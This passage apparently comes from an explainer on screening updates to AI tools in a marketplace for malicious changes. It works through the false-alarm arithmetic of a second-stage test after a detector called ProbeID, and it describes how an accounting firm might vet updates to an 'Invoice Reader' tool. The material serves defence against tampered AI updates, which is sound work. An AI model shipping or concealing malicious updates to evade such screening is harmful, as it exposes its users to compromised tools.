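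ProbeID abstains when its evidence doesn't clearly favour one candidate. A marketplace could similarly hold each flagged update and run a second test. If that test detects 90 per cent of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 4.4 malicious updates and 8.5 honest ones remain flagged, so about a third of the alerts are real. The overall detection rate falls from 97 to 87 per cent. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If both flag the same harmless changes, such as rewritten descriptions, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Holding an update also leaves users exposed if it fixes a security flaw in the old version.

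For Invoice Reader, the accounting firm might block a file with an invalid signature and ask an employee about an update that requests network access. If a new version's answers differ on 5 of 100 sample invoices, the firm could keep using version 1.4 and test 300 more invoices. If a hosted model's answers change slightly, the firm could log the change and compare it with answers from the following weeks, as long as an employee checks the totals before the firm pays anyone.
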